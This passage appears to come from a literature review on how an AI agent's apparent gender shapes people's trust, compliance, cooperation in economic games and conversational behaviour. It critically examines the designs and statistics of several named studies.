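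Even the younger male voice's small lead may be due to the cases it presented, because each voice always presented its own set of six cases. Goodman balanced the sets for urgency, but the advice may still have seemed more convincing in some sets than in others. Rotating the sets among the voices across participants would have separated the effect of the voice from the effect of the cases.

Participants who trusted the voices more also tended to say they would rely on them more (correlation 0.48). However, older participants were considerably more willing than younger ones to follow the advice (6.07 against 5.40), although they trusted the voices about as much (3.25 against 3.16). A study that measured only trust would have missed this difference. The answers don't establish whether older participants would actually have gone to a doctor more often.

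An imaginary investment also measures stated intention rather than behaviour. In *Trusting Chatbots*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Qiu (2019) had 116 psychology students use a scripted investment chatbot called either Paul or Anna, with a matching photograph. Half of the versions also mentioned an option to donate to charity. Every student received the same recommendation and then said how much of an imaginary €1,000 they would invest in it. Qiu calls this "behavioral trust", although no one invested any money.

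The chatbot's gender had no significant effect on rated trust or on the imagined investment, so the two measures agreed. Students would have invested an average of €596 with Paul and €598 with Anna. Because the amounts varied so much between students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −€100 to €100, and the study can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction. The sample included only 28 men, too few to show whether men and women responded differently. The chatbots had mentioned €800 as the minimum investment, and €800 was the most common answer. If many students simply remembered that figure, the task was not very sensitive to what they thought of the chatbot.

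The thesis is student work, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment. It also appears to contain at least one error. In two of the four conditions, the average and spread for trust are identical to those for warmth, which suggests that someone copied figures into the wrong row. The small differences in trust between conditions are therefore not worth interpreting.

A larger study, Reinkemeier and Gnewuch's *Match or Mismatch?* (2022), also found that matching the agent's gender to the user's had no significant effect on ratings of trust. In the experiment, 380 people listened to a recorded conversation between a voice assistant and a customer buying a book. They imagined being the customer and then rated their trust in the assistant's integrity, competence and benevolence. Matching the voice to the participant's personality, extraverted or introverted, did increase trust, so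 the experiment could detect at least some effects of a voice.

This result counts against a strong preference for one's own gender in ratings, at least in online shopping. It provides little evidence about compliance, since participants listened to someone else's purchase and made no decision themselves. Together, the null results from 2019 to 2024 make a large, general gender bias in trust or intended reliance seem unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a bias in what people do, because none of these three studies recorded a decision with consequences.

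### Task difficulty

People follow others partly to fit in (normative influence) and partly to be right (informational influence), as Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring the Effects of Gender on Online Social Conformity*. Informational influence should matter more when people are unsure of the answer. Midden and colleagues found that computer agents made people conform only when the task was very difficult.

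A study of agent gender can miss a bias because its questions are too easy or too hard. Participants who know nearly every answer have no reason to follow either voice, while those who know none may follow both voices almost every time. Researchers can test the questions beforehand and choose ones that people often get wrong but can still reason about.

Difficulty also matters when researchers compare topics. Suppose people follow a male voice's advice more often on car repairs than on childcare. This could reflect a stereotype, or the car questions could be harder. To distinguish these explanations, researchers should also have a female voice give the same advice on the same questions. If people follow her advice more often on car repairs than on childcare too, and the difference is the same size, difficulty is the better explanation.

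### Stakes and the kind of advice

In Goodman's study, the advice mattered more than the voice that gave it. Older participants gave an average of 6.37 out of 7 for following advice to seek immediate care and 5.59 for following advice to treat themselves at home. The biggest gap between any two voices was 0.26. Younger participants' averages for the two kinds of advice were closer, at 5.41 and 5.20.

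Goodman suggests that people were more willing to follow advice when ignoring it would be riskier. Seeing a doctor is usually the cautious choice, so someone might accept that advice from a voice they barely trust. Advice to stay at home is a better test of reliance, because following it means depending on the assistant to be right. If a study gave a male voice more of the cautious recommendations, people could follow that voice more often for reasons that looked like gender bias but came from the advice itself.

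Real consequences may also change how much people rely on an agent. Qiu cites earlier research in which real money tended to have stronger effects than imaginary money. The effect on gender bias is hard to predict. A customer with savings at risk might examine the advice more carefully and attend less to the voice, or might feel uncertain and rely on a stereotype about who understands money. Researchers could test this by paying some participants according to their final decisions and the rest a fixed amount.

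### Voice clarity and quality

In Crowell and colleagues' experiment, 44 students answered questions that a robot or a loudspeaker asked in a male or female synthetic voice. Women found the female voice significantly harder to understand than the male one, while men found the two about equally clear. If the agent had been giving instructions, this difference alone could have made women less likely to follow the female voice, which would have looked like bias against a female agent.

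Crowell and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting their results statistically for how clear each student found the voice. But students rated clarity after the interaction, so someone with a low opinion of a female agent might also call it unclear. The adjustment would then remove part of the bias the researchers wanted to measure. A safer method would be to choose equally clear voices beforehand, by asking other listeners to transcribe each voice and counting their mistakes.

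Clear voices can still differ in how human they sound. In *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), participants played a trivia game with a computer that used either recorded human or synthetic speech. They conformed more to suggestions in recorded speech, but their responses also depended on their cognitive style, or how much they relied on analysis or intuition.

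Voice quality may explain some of the younger male voice's small advantage in Goodman's study. In optional comments, seven people described that voice as human-like, compared with one for the younger female voice and none for the two older voices. It also received the fewest comments about sounding artificial. Only about half of the participants commented on the voices, so this evidence is only suggestive. But the study used just one male and one female source voice, so it could not separate gender from the voices' other qualities.

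### The wish to please and the presence of others

Participants may obey an agent because they think the experimenter wants them to. A student who hears a robot ask for help in a laboratory knows that a researcher wrote the request. If this makes nearly everyone comply, the study could miss a real difference between male and female agents because compliance with both is already close to its maximum. If participants guess that the study is about sexism, some may follow the female agent more often to avoid appearing prejudiced. Behavioural measures are therefore subject to some of the same pressures as questionnaires.

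Bystanders can also affect compliance. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics*, a summary of the Boston donation research, reports that people were more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand. Siegel's master's thesis on the same research, *Persuasive Robotics*, also lists touch, physical distance and how autonomous the robot seemed among the factors with a large influence. If more people were watching when the female robot asked for money, it could have received more donations for that reason alone. Random assignment makes such an imbalance less likely, and researchers can check for it by recording who was present.

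Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes research in which a service robot's apparent gender mainly affected customers who felt they had little power, and "male" robots influenced them more. The researchers then recruited 156 US university students for a second study because students often depend on people with authority over them. Students may also feel less free to refuse a request in a university laboratory. A gender difference might therefore be larger among students than among the general public, or harder to detect because they comply with every request.

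Researchers can reduce the pressure by giving participants a cover story and letting them decide in private. Goodman told participants that a design team wanted feedback on prototypes of a medical assistant, and they took part on their own computers. Researchers could also measure the pressure directly, as they would with a questionnaire, by having an experimenter watch half the participants while the other half decide alone. If people follow the male agent more often only when someone is watching, the gap may reflect what they thought the experimenter expected more than how they would treat the agent at home.

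## Cooperation games with gendered partners

In a cooperation game, a person and an agent each make a choice, and the two choices together determine what each earns. Researchers vary the agent's gender and record whether people choose differently. The agent makes no requests and gives no advice, so participants cannot comply with it just to please the experimenter.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known cooperation game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version researchers have used with gendered agents, each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 points and the other player gets the lowest score possible in the game. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* describes a similar game in which a player facing a defector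 gets 0 points for cooperating and 30 for defecting.

With these payoffs, a player earns 30 points more by defecting, whatever the partner does (100 instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both defect, each earns 40 points fewer than if both had cooperated.

Bias is harder to disguise in a cooperation game than in a rating because the player's choice affects their payoff. A bank customer who thinks less of a female-sounding assistant can raise its rating from 4 to 5 without losing anything, but a player who cooperates with a female partner only to look fair gives up 30 points, much as someone who donates to a robot gives up money. How much this discourages disguise depends on what the points are worth. A choice between two options also hides small differences in attitude that a seven-point scale might detect.

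### Bots with gender labels

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) ran the main study of gender in these games, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*. In July 2023 they recruited 402 people in the UK, 223 women and 179 men, who had all passed a quiz on the rules. Each person played ten one-shot games, each with a new partner. In the first two, participants knew only whether the partner was a human or an AI bot. The other eight combined each type of partner with each of four gender labels, in random order.

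The partners were only labels, each consisting of an icon and a line of text. A program chose all their moves at random, so differences in how people treated them can't be due to how they played. People cooperated at these rates:

| Partner's label | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

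People defected most against the male-labelled bot, about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the female-labelled one. Both sexes cooperated more with female-labelled bots than with male-labelled ones (women 61% versus 44%, men 48% versus 36%), so a preference for one's own gender can't explain the overall pattern.

The bots' gender may have meant more to participants than a voice or name would. Bazazi and colleagues told participants that the bots had learned by watching humans play and by playing one another, and that each bot then had to identify as a gender "based on their experience with the game". A participant could reasonably take "female" as a clue to how that bot had learned to play. Designers choose the gender of a commercial voice assistant, so it provides no such clue.

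Each participant also saw all eight labels and could have guessed what the study was about. Cooperating with female partners to avoid seeming sexist would have cost them little. The average bonus was £3.91 for ten games, so if points converted to money at a constant rate, 30 points were worth a little over 20p.

### Four motives from a choice and a prediction

People can defect because they want the extra points or because they fear that their partner will defect. To separate these motives, Bazazi and colleagues also asked participants in each game what they expected the partner to do. The choice and the prediction together give four combinations:

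| | Expects partner to cooperate | Expects partner to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Mutually beneficial cooperation | Unconditional or "irrational" cooperation |
| Defects | Exploitation | Mutual defection, driven by distrust |

Two bank customers playing against the savings assistant might both defect for different reasons. One might expect it to cooperate and exploit that to get 100 points, while the other might expect it to defect and want to avoid getting nothing. A researcher who recorded only their choices could not tell these motives apart.

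The method combines a behavioural measure, the player's choice in the game, with an explicit one, the player's prediction of the partner's choice. Bonuses depended on performance in the game, and the paper mentions no reward for accurate predictions. Someone who defected out of greed could therefore claim to have expected the partner to defect, which would make exploitation look like distrust. Paying for correct predictions would discourage this. A yes-or-no prediction also fails to distinguish a player who is 55% sure of cooperation from one who is 95% sure.

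Researchers can also separate the motives by changing the payoffs. If someone who cooperated with a defector got 30 points instead of 0, fear would no longer be a financial reason to defect. In *Large losses from little lies*, Drouvelis, Gerson and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 966 people using a game with this property. Two players who both "split" a pot got £10 each, a player who "stole" from a splitter got £20, and anyone whose partner stole got nothing, whether they split or stole.

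Distrust still seemed to affect people's choices. When some players could misrepresent their gender, cooperation fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points, partly because people whose partners might be doing so stole more often. They may have wanted to stop a suspected cheat from taking the whole pot. Different payoffs therefore make motives less ambiguous, but some ambiguity remains.

### Exploitation and the choice of denominator

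Bazazi and colleagues report that, with human and AI partners combined, 48.6% of people who defected against female partners had expected them to cooperate, compared with 18.4% for male partners. These percentages leave out everyone who expected cooperation and cooperated in return, so they don't show that people are more than twice as willing to exploit a female partner who they think will cooperate.

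The published rates imply that participants who expected their partner to cooperate defected about 28% of the time, whether the partner was female or male. In 1,000 encounters with female partners, participants would defect in 414 and cooperate in 586. They would have expected the partner to cooperate in 201 of the defections (48.6%), which count as exploitation, and in 529 of the acts of cooperation (90.2%). This makes 201 defections in the 730 encounters where participants expected cooperation. In 1,000 encounters with male partners, there would be 111 defections in 401 such encounters.

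The same calculation is possible for all four labels. In the table below, only the second row comes directly from the paper, and the others are calculations from its percentages:

| Human and AI partners combined | Female | Male | Non-binary | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants defected | 41% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Exploitation, as a share of defections | 48.6% | 18.4% | 44.8% | 36.7% |
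| Exploitation, as a share of all encounters | 20% | 11% | 22% | 19% |
| Participants expected cooperation | 73% | 40% | 66% | 61% |
| Exploitation, as a share of those expecting cooperation | 28% | 28% | 34% | 31% |

People exploited female partners more often than male ones (in 20% of encounters against 11%) because they expected cooperation from 73% of female partners and only 40% of male ones. When they expected cooperation, they exploited female and male partners equally often and non-binary partners most often. The share of defections does not show that non-binary partners were exploited most.

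The equal rates of 28% don't prove that people are equally willing to exploit both genders. Only 40% expected a male partner to cooperate, and they may have been unusually trusting people who rarely exploit anyone. A fairer test would compare the choices of people who expected cooperation from both a female and a male partner. Bazazi and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could make this comparison.

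Among AI partners, Bazazi and colleagues found that the motive to exploit was most common against bots labelled female. This could again reflect expectations, since by this definition people can exploit only a partner they expect to cooperate. The same data could show how many people expected each bot to cooperate and how many of those people exploited it.

People exploited bots more often than humans. With all four gender labels combined, exploitation made up 41.1% of defections against bots and 29.9% of those against humans, or about 21% and 15% of all encounters. According to the paper's summary, people distrusted male-labelled bots more than male-labelled humans, but in its results, defection out of distrust was most common against male-labelled humans.

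The expectation that female partners will cooperate seems to come from beliefs about people. Drouvelis and colleagues cite research in which both men and women expected women to cooperate substantially more than men in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The personality trait of behavioral inhibition modulates perceptions of moral character* describes another human study in which participants also said that women were more likely to cooperate, but did not choose to play with women more often. People can therefore state this belief without it affecting whom they choose. With the labelled partners, the choices were consistent with the expectation.

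### The strength of the statistical evidence

The difference between the female and male labels is the best-supported result. For AI partners, it was 14.7 percentage points. A calculation from the published rates, treating each decision as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 22 points.

There is much less evidence that the effect of a partner's gender depends on whether the partner is an AI. People cooperated significantly less with female-labelled bots than with female-labelled humans (p = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after a standard correction for all four. A single test covering all the labels was not significant (p = 0.49).

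That second p-value appears to be wrong, though correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. It matches the reported chi-squared statistic of 6.45 only if the test had seven degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent differences a test examines). Comparing humans with bots under four labels involves four degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.17.

The tests also treat the 3,216 decisions in the gender-labelled games as if each came from a different person, although every participant made eight. Bazazi and colleagues do not describe a term for the individual participant in their regression either. Treating the decisions as independent probably makes the tests too conservative when comparing labels. A generous person tends to cooperate with both female and male partners, so the difference between one person's two choices varies less than the difference between two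 people's choices.

For comparisons between participants, by contrast, the test overstates the evidence. Women cooperated in about 52% of games and men in about 45%. If any two decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, eight decisions would provide only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Researchers can avoid this error by giving each participant their own baseline in the model, or by adjusting the standard errors for the correlation between decisions by the same person.

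Bazazi and colleagues also ran 100 simulations in which they shuffled choices and predictions to break any link between them. They tested whether their real results differed from the average simulation. This test is easy to pass, because the average becomes more precise with every simulation they add. For partner gender, the weakest result had a t-value of about 3.3, which puts it only a third of a standard deviation from the average simulation. Chance alone would often produce a gap that size. A more informative test would count how many of the 100 simulations produced a result as extreme as the real one.

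### Investment games with voices and robots

An investment game measures trust in finer steps than a choice between cooperating and defecting. The player decides how much money to send to a partner, the amount grows before the partner receives it, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending more shows more trust because the partner could keep it all.

In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) used this game to test whether a trustworthy-sounding voice attracts more money. They recorded 12 men saying short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me" in a cheerful and a neutral style, and chose one of the men for the game. Separate groups of 24 listeners rated his cheerful voice 5.29 out of 7 for trustworthiness and his neutral one 4.17.

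Another 80 people then played 20 rounds, each hearing only one of the two voices. They had 10 units of play money per round, and whatever they invested tripled. Their partner was a program that returned either 120% to 240% of the investment (generous) or 0% to 120% (mean). Players believed that their bonus depended on their success, but everyone received the same amount.

| Average investment (units) | Cheerful voice | Neutral voice |
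|---|---|---|
| Generous partner | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean partner | 4.00 | 4.46 |

Investments depended heavily on the partner's behaviour and hardly at all on its voice. Knight and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. The results were about ten times more likely if voice had no influence on overall investments than if it had.

The first round is more relevant to a one-shot game, since players knew nothing yet about how the partner behaved. They invested 6.15 units with the cheerful voice and 5.70 with the neutral one. The Bayes factor was inconclusive, so a first impression may have had a small effect that soon faded as players gained experience with the partner. The gap between the voices was about 1.0 standard deviation in the ratings and about 0.2 in these first investments.

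Both voices in this study belonged to the same man, so it was not about gender. It matters here because a researcher who had only the ratings would have expected a difference in behaviour that barely appeared, if at all. However, the raters and the players were different people, so the results can't show whether someone who found the voice trustworthy still declined to invest more.

Voices have affected investments in other experiments. *Trust in artificial voices* describes three such games, two with computer agents that had different British accents and one with a robot that had a natural or synthetic voice. The effect of the voice depended on whether the agent behaved well. Knight and colleagues point out that the agents in that line of research often talked about the game itself and sometimes promised to repay the player. People may have been responding to the promise as well as the voice,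 and they may have felt more cheated when a trustworthy-sounding agent broke it.

*Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018) varied a robot's gender in a game based partly on the investment game. Seventy-two people made ten choices about a drink for an alien. They could ask for advice from a robot with a projected male or female face and a matching voice, and a hidden experimenter controlled what it advised. Choosing alone cost one credit and asking the robot for help cost two, so each request for help showed some trust in the robot.

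The robot's gender had no significant effect on how often people asked it for help or how much they said they trusted it. People asked the female robot for help 5.03 times on average and the male one 4.59 times, and their trust ratings were similar too. A friendlier-looking face increased both requests and trust ratings, so the measures could detect some differences between robots. But the correlation between a person's trust rating and how often they asked for help was only 0.15 and not significant, so one measure can't replace the other.

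The robot was also on the participant's side, so people had no reason to exploit it. The study therefore provides little evidence about the greed or fear that a Prisoner's Dilemma can provoke.

### Partners built on language models

Recent studies have used real language models as partners, but they have mostly varied what people know about the partner or how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged two rounds of messages with a new partner before each choice. They cooperated as much with agents designed to be fair as with other humans, and less with agents designed to be selfish or always cooperative. The paper does not describe any treatment that varied the agent's gender.

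*When Trust Collides* (2025) reports a gender difference between participants. Men cooperated 58% of the time when they believed their partner was human, 51% when they believed it was a language model and 42% when they believed it was a rule-based program. In Bazazi and colleagues' study, men also cooperated less with bots than with humans, while women treated the two almost alike.

The effect of an AI label also varies with the setting, and the effect of a gender label may too. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Americans cooperated with 49% of humans and 36% of AI agents, while people in Japan cooperated with 41% of humans and 42% of AI agents. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed money to a group that included a bot and saw only the group's combined contributions. Calling the bot an AI changed people's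 contributions by less than 5% of their starting money. The label might have a larger effect when people can see what the AI does. A gender label could likewise matter less in a group than in a game with one named partner.

Researchers could now let people talk with a male- or female-voiced version of the same language model before deciding whether to cooperate with it. They would first check that the model makes equally convincing promises in both voices. Having people play several rounds would show whether they still expect less cooperation from the male-sounding agent after it has cooperated with them.

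## Interruptions, reactions and wording in conversation

The rules of a cooperation game limit a person's behaviour to a choice or an amount of money, but in conversation people talk over an assistant, laugh at its mistakes, thank it, call it "she" or swear at it. Researchers have to quantify these behaviours before they can compare how people treat male and female agents.

### Coding schemes and agreement between coders

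Researchers start with a coding scheme, a set of written rules for what to record. Mahmood and Huang studied whether people interrupt a voice assistant that has made a mistake. When their assistant found the wrong product, it named the product and asked whether to add it to the cart. Coders recorded an interruption if the participant began talking before the question ended. They counted occurrences of some other behaviours, so each smile, laugh or raised eyebrow added one to a participant's total for non-verbal reactions.

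Coders still have to use their judgement, for example about whether a twitch of the mouth is a smile, so two people usually code some of the same recordings separately. If the behaviour is rare, they can agree on most cases by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 exchanges as interruptions, but only 5 of these are the same exchanges. They agree on those 5 and on 85 exchanges without an interruption, which makes 90%. Two people who each marked 10 exchanges at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

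kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can also be well below raw agreement in real data. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) had a language model judge whether users who swore were really attacking the chatbot. One of the researchers then judged some of the same messages without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on 90.9% of these messages, but kappa was only 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement.

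Low agreement between raters can also mean that the material is ambiguous. For *Alexa, Google, Siri*, two researchers judged whether assistants' replies sounded human. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for Alexa but 0.55 for Google Assistant, whose replies included jokes about being stuck inside a device.

For counts, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when recordings that get a high count from one coder also get a high count from the other. Mahmood and Huang's coders reached 0.90 for non-verbal reactions and 0.84 for verbal ones. On yes-or-no measures such as interruptions during errors, they agreed every time. But both coders watched only 10% of the videos, or about 25 conversations. People rarely interrupted, so these conversations probably included only three or four interruptions.

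The coders then split the remaining videos equally. Their version of the correlation ignores constant differences between coders, so it would be no lower if one coder had counted an extra smile in every conversation. Such a habit would not distort comparisons between voices if the same coder handled all six of a participant's conversations, but it could distort a comparison between men and women if one coder had more of the men.

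Coders' own stereotypes can also affect the data. Someone who hears a man talking to a female-sounding assistant may be quicker to see a smile as friendly or an interruption as rude. To prevent this, coders can watch facial reactions with the sound off. For interruptions, researchers can replace the assistant's speech with a tone that starts and stops at the same moments.

### The shopping experiment

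Mahmood and Huang, at Johns Hopkins University, released their experiment as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2024. They asked participants for ratings and recorded their behaviour on video. Their main analysis covered 21 women and 19 men with an average age of 26.

Each participant used a mock smart speaker for six shopping tasks, with a different assistant each time. The assistants had names chosen not to suggest a gender, such as Galaxy and Dot. In each task, the participant ordered five items by voice, and the assistant misunderstood one of them by confusing words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". It found the right item on the second attempt, and then either apologised and explained the mistake or offered a $10 credit. An experimenter behind a partition in the same room chose every reply from a set of recordings.

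The assistants had a feminine, masculine or ambiguous synthetic voice. Every participant heard each voice twice, once with an apology and once with compensation, and filled in a questionnaire after each task.

Voice gender did affect the ratings. Participants rated the feminine voice as more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83 out of 5) and warmer than the ambiguous one (4.03 against 3.79). The researchers had expected the opposite result for competence. They suggest that people associate women with competence in supportive roles. Voice gender had no significant effect on participants' satisfaction with how the assistant handled its mistake.

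Men reacted non-verbally more often to the feminine voice than to the masculine one, with an average of 1.08 reactions per conversation against 0.53, not counting reactions to the error itself. The gap was wider when the assistant apologised, at 1.47 against 0.61. Women's non-verbal reactions did not differ significantly between the voices. Voice gender also had no significant effect on spoken reactions, such as thanking the assistant.

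Men interrupted the assistant in 19.8% of the conversations in which they noticed its error, compared with 9.6% for women. The researchers also counted other occasions when the participant and the assistant talked over each other. With men, this happened more often when the assistant offered compensation than when it apologised (0.34 times per conversation against 0.17). With the ambiguous voice, it also happened more often after compensation than after an apology (0.33 against 0.08). The experimenter decided when each recording started, so their timing could have caused some of this overlap.

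### Problems with the voices and the tables

The voice intended to be ambiguous sounded somewhat masculine. The researchers made it by raising the pitch of the masculine voice, and 16 people in a pilot study rated it 3.25 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). In the main experiment its average rating was 3.93, about halfway between the midpoint and the masculine voice's 4.89. The results are therefore weak evidence for Mahmood and Huang's suggestion that ambiguous voices could reduce bias.

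Participants also rated the feminine voice as the most human-sounding, at 3.36 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the masculine voice and 2.59 for the ambiguous one. The experiment used only one voice of each kind, so it can't show whether the feminine voice seemed more competent because of its gender or because it was better synthetic speech.

Some figures in the preprint's tables are clearly wrong. The average warmth ratings for apology and compensation, 3.98 and 3.80, appear again in the rows for competence. This would mean that apologising made the assistants seem more competent than compensation did, but according to the text, compensation had that advantage. The same two figures appear a third time as average numbers of interruptions, although the other averages in that part of the table are all below 0.4. Two more competence rows exactly match the rows for satisfaction. The competence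 ratings of the three voices are not among the repeated figures, but anyone citing the effect of apology on competence should check the published version first.

### What interruptions and smiles can mean

Mahmood and Huang describe the men's interruptions as biased behaviour that may reflect men's usual position of authority. But this difference between male and female users is not the same as bias toward a female agent. Voice gender had no significant effect on interruptions (p = 0.435), and the preprint reports no test of whether men interrupted the feminine voice more than the masculine one. The website Change in Content nevertheless reported that men were more likely to interrupt a feminine-voiced assistant.

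The experiment can't rule out such a bias either. The percentages correspond to 21 interruptions by men and 12 by women, or about 11 for each voice. If the conversations are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two voices would extend roughly 11 percentage points in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference such as 10% versus 18%.

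People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to status. A shopper who wants flour and hears the assistant ask about a flower already knows the answer, and cutting in saves a few seconds. To find out whether men interrupt assistants because they feel superior to them, researchers would need a comparison, such as how often the same men interrupt a human shop assistant who makes the same mistake.

Men's non-verbal reactions are better evidence of bias, because the same men responded differently to two voices. The result also fits the earlier finding that men in Boston were more likely to donate to a female robot. But it is unclear what the reactions meant, because the coders counted smiles, laughs, nods, frowns and gestures of confusion together. One man gave the feminine assistants two nods, a smile and a frown, and the masculine ones a single frown, so he scored 4 for the feminine assistants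 and 1 for the masculine ones. Even a smile could express warmth, amusement at a machine apologising, or condescension.

A few expressive people can also skew such small numbers. The averages for assistants that apologised work out at about 28 reactions by men to the feminine voice and 11 to the masculine one. One man laughed six times at the first and once at the second, accounting for around a third of the gap. The researchers also ran many tests, which makes an isolated p-value of 0.029 less convincing. The difference in how human the voices sounded is a less likely explanation, since women heard the same voices and did not react in this way.

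Researchers could make reactions easier to interpret by coding friendly, mocking and confused reactions separately, and by showing participants the video afterwards and asking what they were thinking. They should also divide the number of reactions by the length of the conversation, because someone who asks one assistant for more options has a longer conversation and so more time to smile at it.

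### The words people use

Software can do much of the coding of transcripts. Many researchers use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates what share of a text's words belong to categories such as positive emotion. It is quick and applies the same rules to every text, but it can't recognise sarcasm. If a customer told the assistant "Great, flowers again, just what I needed", LIWC would score the remark as positive.

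Language models can take context into account when rating messages. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used a version of Claude to rate messages that users had sent to human agents and to assistants built on language models. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality. The study did not compare male and female agents. Researchers who use the method for this should first remove the agent's name from the transcript, since a model might rate the same message differently if it is addressed to "Anna" rather than "Paul".

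*Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (Liu, 2024) sets out a research programme on ordinary conversation, because earlier work on how people talk to female agents had concentrated on aggression and abuse. Liu's dissertation, *Gender identity and influence in human-machine communication* (2024), reports four studies. In the first, 36 people talked freely with Alexa in a laboratory, and Liu looked for gendered patterns in the transcripts. In the second, 250 people chatted online with a gendered chatbot. Their emotions, tone and engagement varied with the combination of the user's gender and the chatbot's.

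In the early results, men wrote more concisely and less emotionally than women. Men talking to male agents seemed especially engaged, used many words related to power and rated the agents highly. People preferred a female agent when asked to choose, but rated it less favourably than a male one. Liu suggests that a male agent may have benefited from being unusual, or that people expected more of a female one.

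In the last two studies, Liu used more lifelike virtual humans built on GPT models, and the earlier patterns "were hardly replicated". Perhaps people pay less attention to an agent's gender when it responds to what they wrote. The earlier patterns could also have been chance findings, or have depended on those particular agents. Results from scripted chatbots may not apply to current ones.

### Users who copy the agent's style

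Agents built on language models pose a further problem for studies of wording, because people tend to adapt their language to whoever they are talking to. In *Out of sync* (2026), students worked for five weeks with an AI teammate that was either encouraging or questioning. The encouraging version scored 83.2 for positive tone on the LIWC scale, and the questioning version scored 49.8. The students' language matched their agent's role from the first session, even after the researchers allowed for the content of the message each student was answering.

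If a female agent writes more warmly than a male one, users may write more warmly back even if they have no gender bias. Such a difference between agents could easily arise by accident. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) gave language models male and female personas and put them in scenarios that included abuse. In Llama 2 models, the female personas refused to respond to abuse most often, and in one part of the experiment the male personas chose anger more often than the others. Users talking to these male and female personas would therefore have encountered different behaviour.

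Sometimes the writing style is itself the gender cue. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) describes a chat partner instructed to use language at a set point on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 was very masculine-coded. This design suits a study of how people perceive gender in writing, but it can't show whether people respond to the perceived gender or to the style that conveys it. The researchers read some transcripts but did not have people systematically check the model's replies, so it is also uncertain how closely the language followed the scale.

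Researchers could separate the effect of gender from that of style by varying both. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one that had the same task. If each chatbot had a male name for half its users and a female name for the other half, the results would show whether the name matters when the style is the same. The name should appear on the user's screen but not in the model's instructions. If a user types the name, the software can replace it with a neutral one before the message reaches the model.

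### Pronouns

The pronouns people use for an assistant can show what gender they perceive without anyone asking them. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected 39,123 customer reviews and Reddit posts in March 2021 for their paper *Alexa, Google, Siri*, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant.

| | She/her | He/him | It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (Google Play reviews) | 77% | 0% | 20% |
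| Siri (Reddit) | 81% | 6% | 11% |
| Google Assistant (Google Play reviews) | 37% | 6% | 55% |
| Google Assistant (Reddit) | 11% | 4% | 80% |

These are percentages of pronouns, so a person who writes "she" ten times counts ten times as much as someone who writes it once. Alexa and Google Assistant both had a female voice by default, and Google Assistant's neutral name may be one reason people called it "she" less often. But the assistants differed in many other ways, and the two rows for Google Assistant show how much the pattern depends on where people were writing.

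The pronoun people use for an agent is useful as a manipulation check, but it is weak evidence of bias. Someone who calls Alexa "she" either thinks of it as female or has picked up the habit from advertisements and friends, but wouldn't necessarily treat a male version differently. At the time, Alexa had no male voice for comparison.

### Explanations and personal information

People may also explain more to a listener who they think knows less. *Eliciting information from people with a gendered humanoid robot* (Powers, Kramer and colleagues, 2005) used this idea to detect a stereotype without asking about it. A robot presented as male or female asked people about dating norms. The researchers expected people to assume that the female robot knew more about dating and to give it shorter explanations. As predicted, people used more words with the male robot.

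Words are easy to count, and participants are unlikely to recognise the count as a measure of sexism. But people might also talk for longer because they enjoy the conversation or because the robot seems not to have understood. Researchers could check for these explanations by coding what the extra words were for. Definitions of basic terms would support the idea that people thought the male robot knew less, while jokes and personal stories would not.

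Studies of self-disclosure, or how much people reveal about themselves, often measure only intentions. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender*, studied AI phone calls that Chinese hospitals could use to follow up with women after childbirth. Their 395 participants rated female voices as warmer and more competent, and people who gave higher ratings were more willing to disclose information. Participants reported their willingness in a questionnaire, so the study doesn't show whether they would actually tell a female voice more. To test this, coders would need to count the personal facts people share in real calls and judge how sensitive each one is.

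### Verbal abuse

In *I hate you!*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) found that users often insulted a chatbot, tested its intelligence and argued about which of them was human. They concluded that people treat a talking computer as something between an object and a person. Some insults are therefore a way of testing or putting down a machine, and a male-looking chatbot could get those too.

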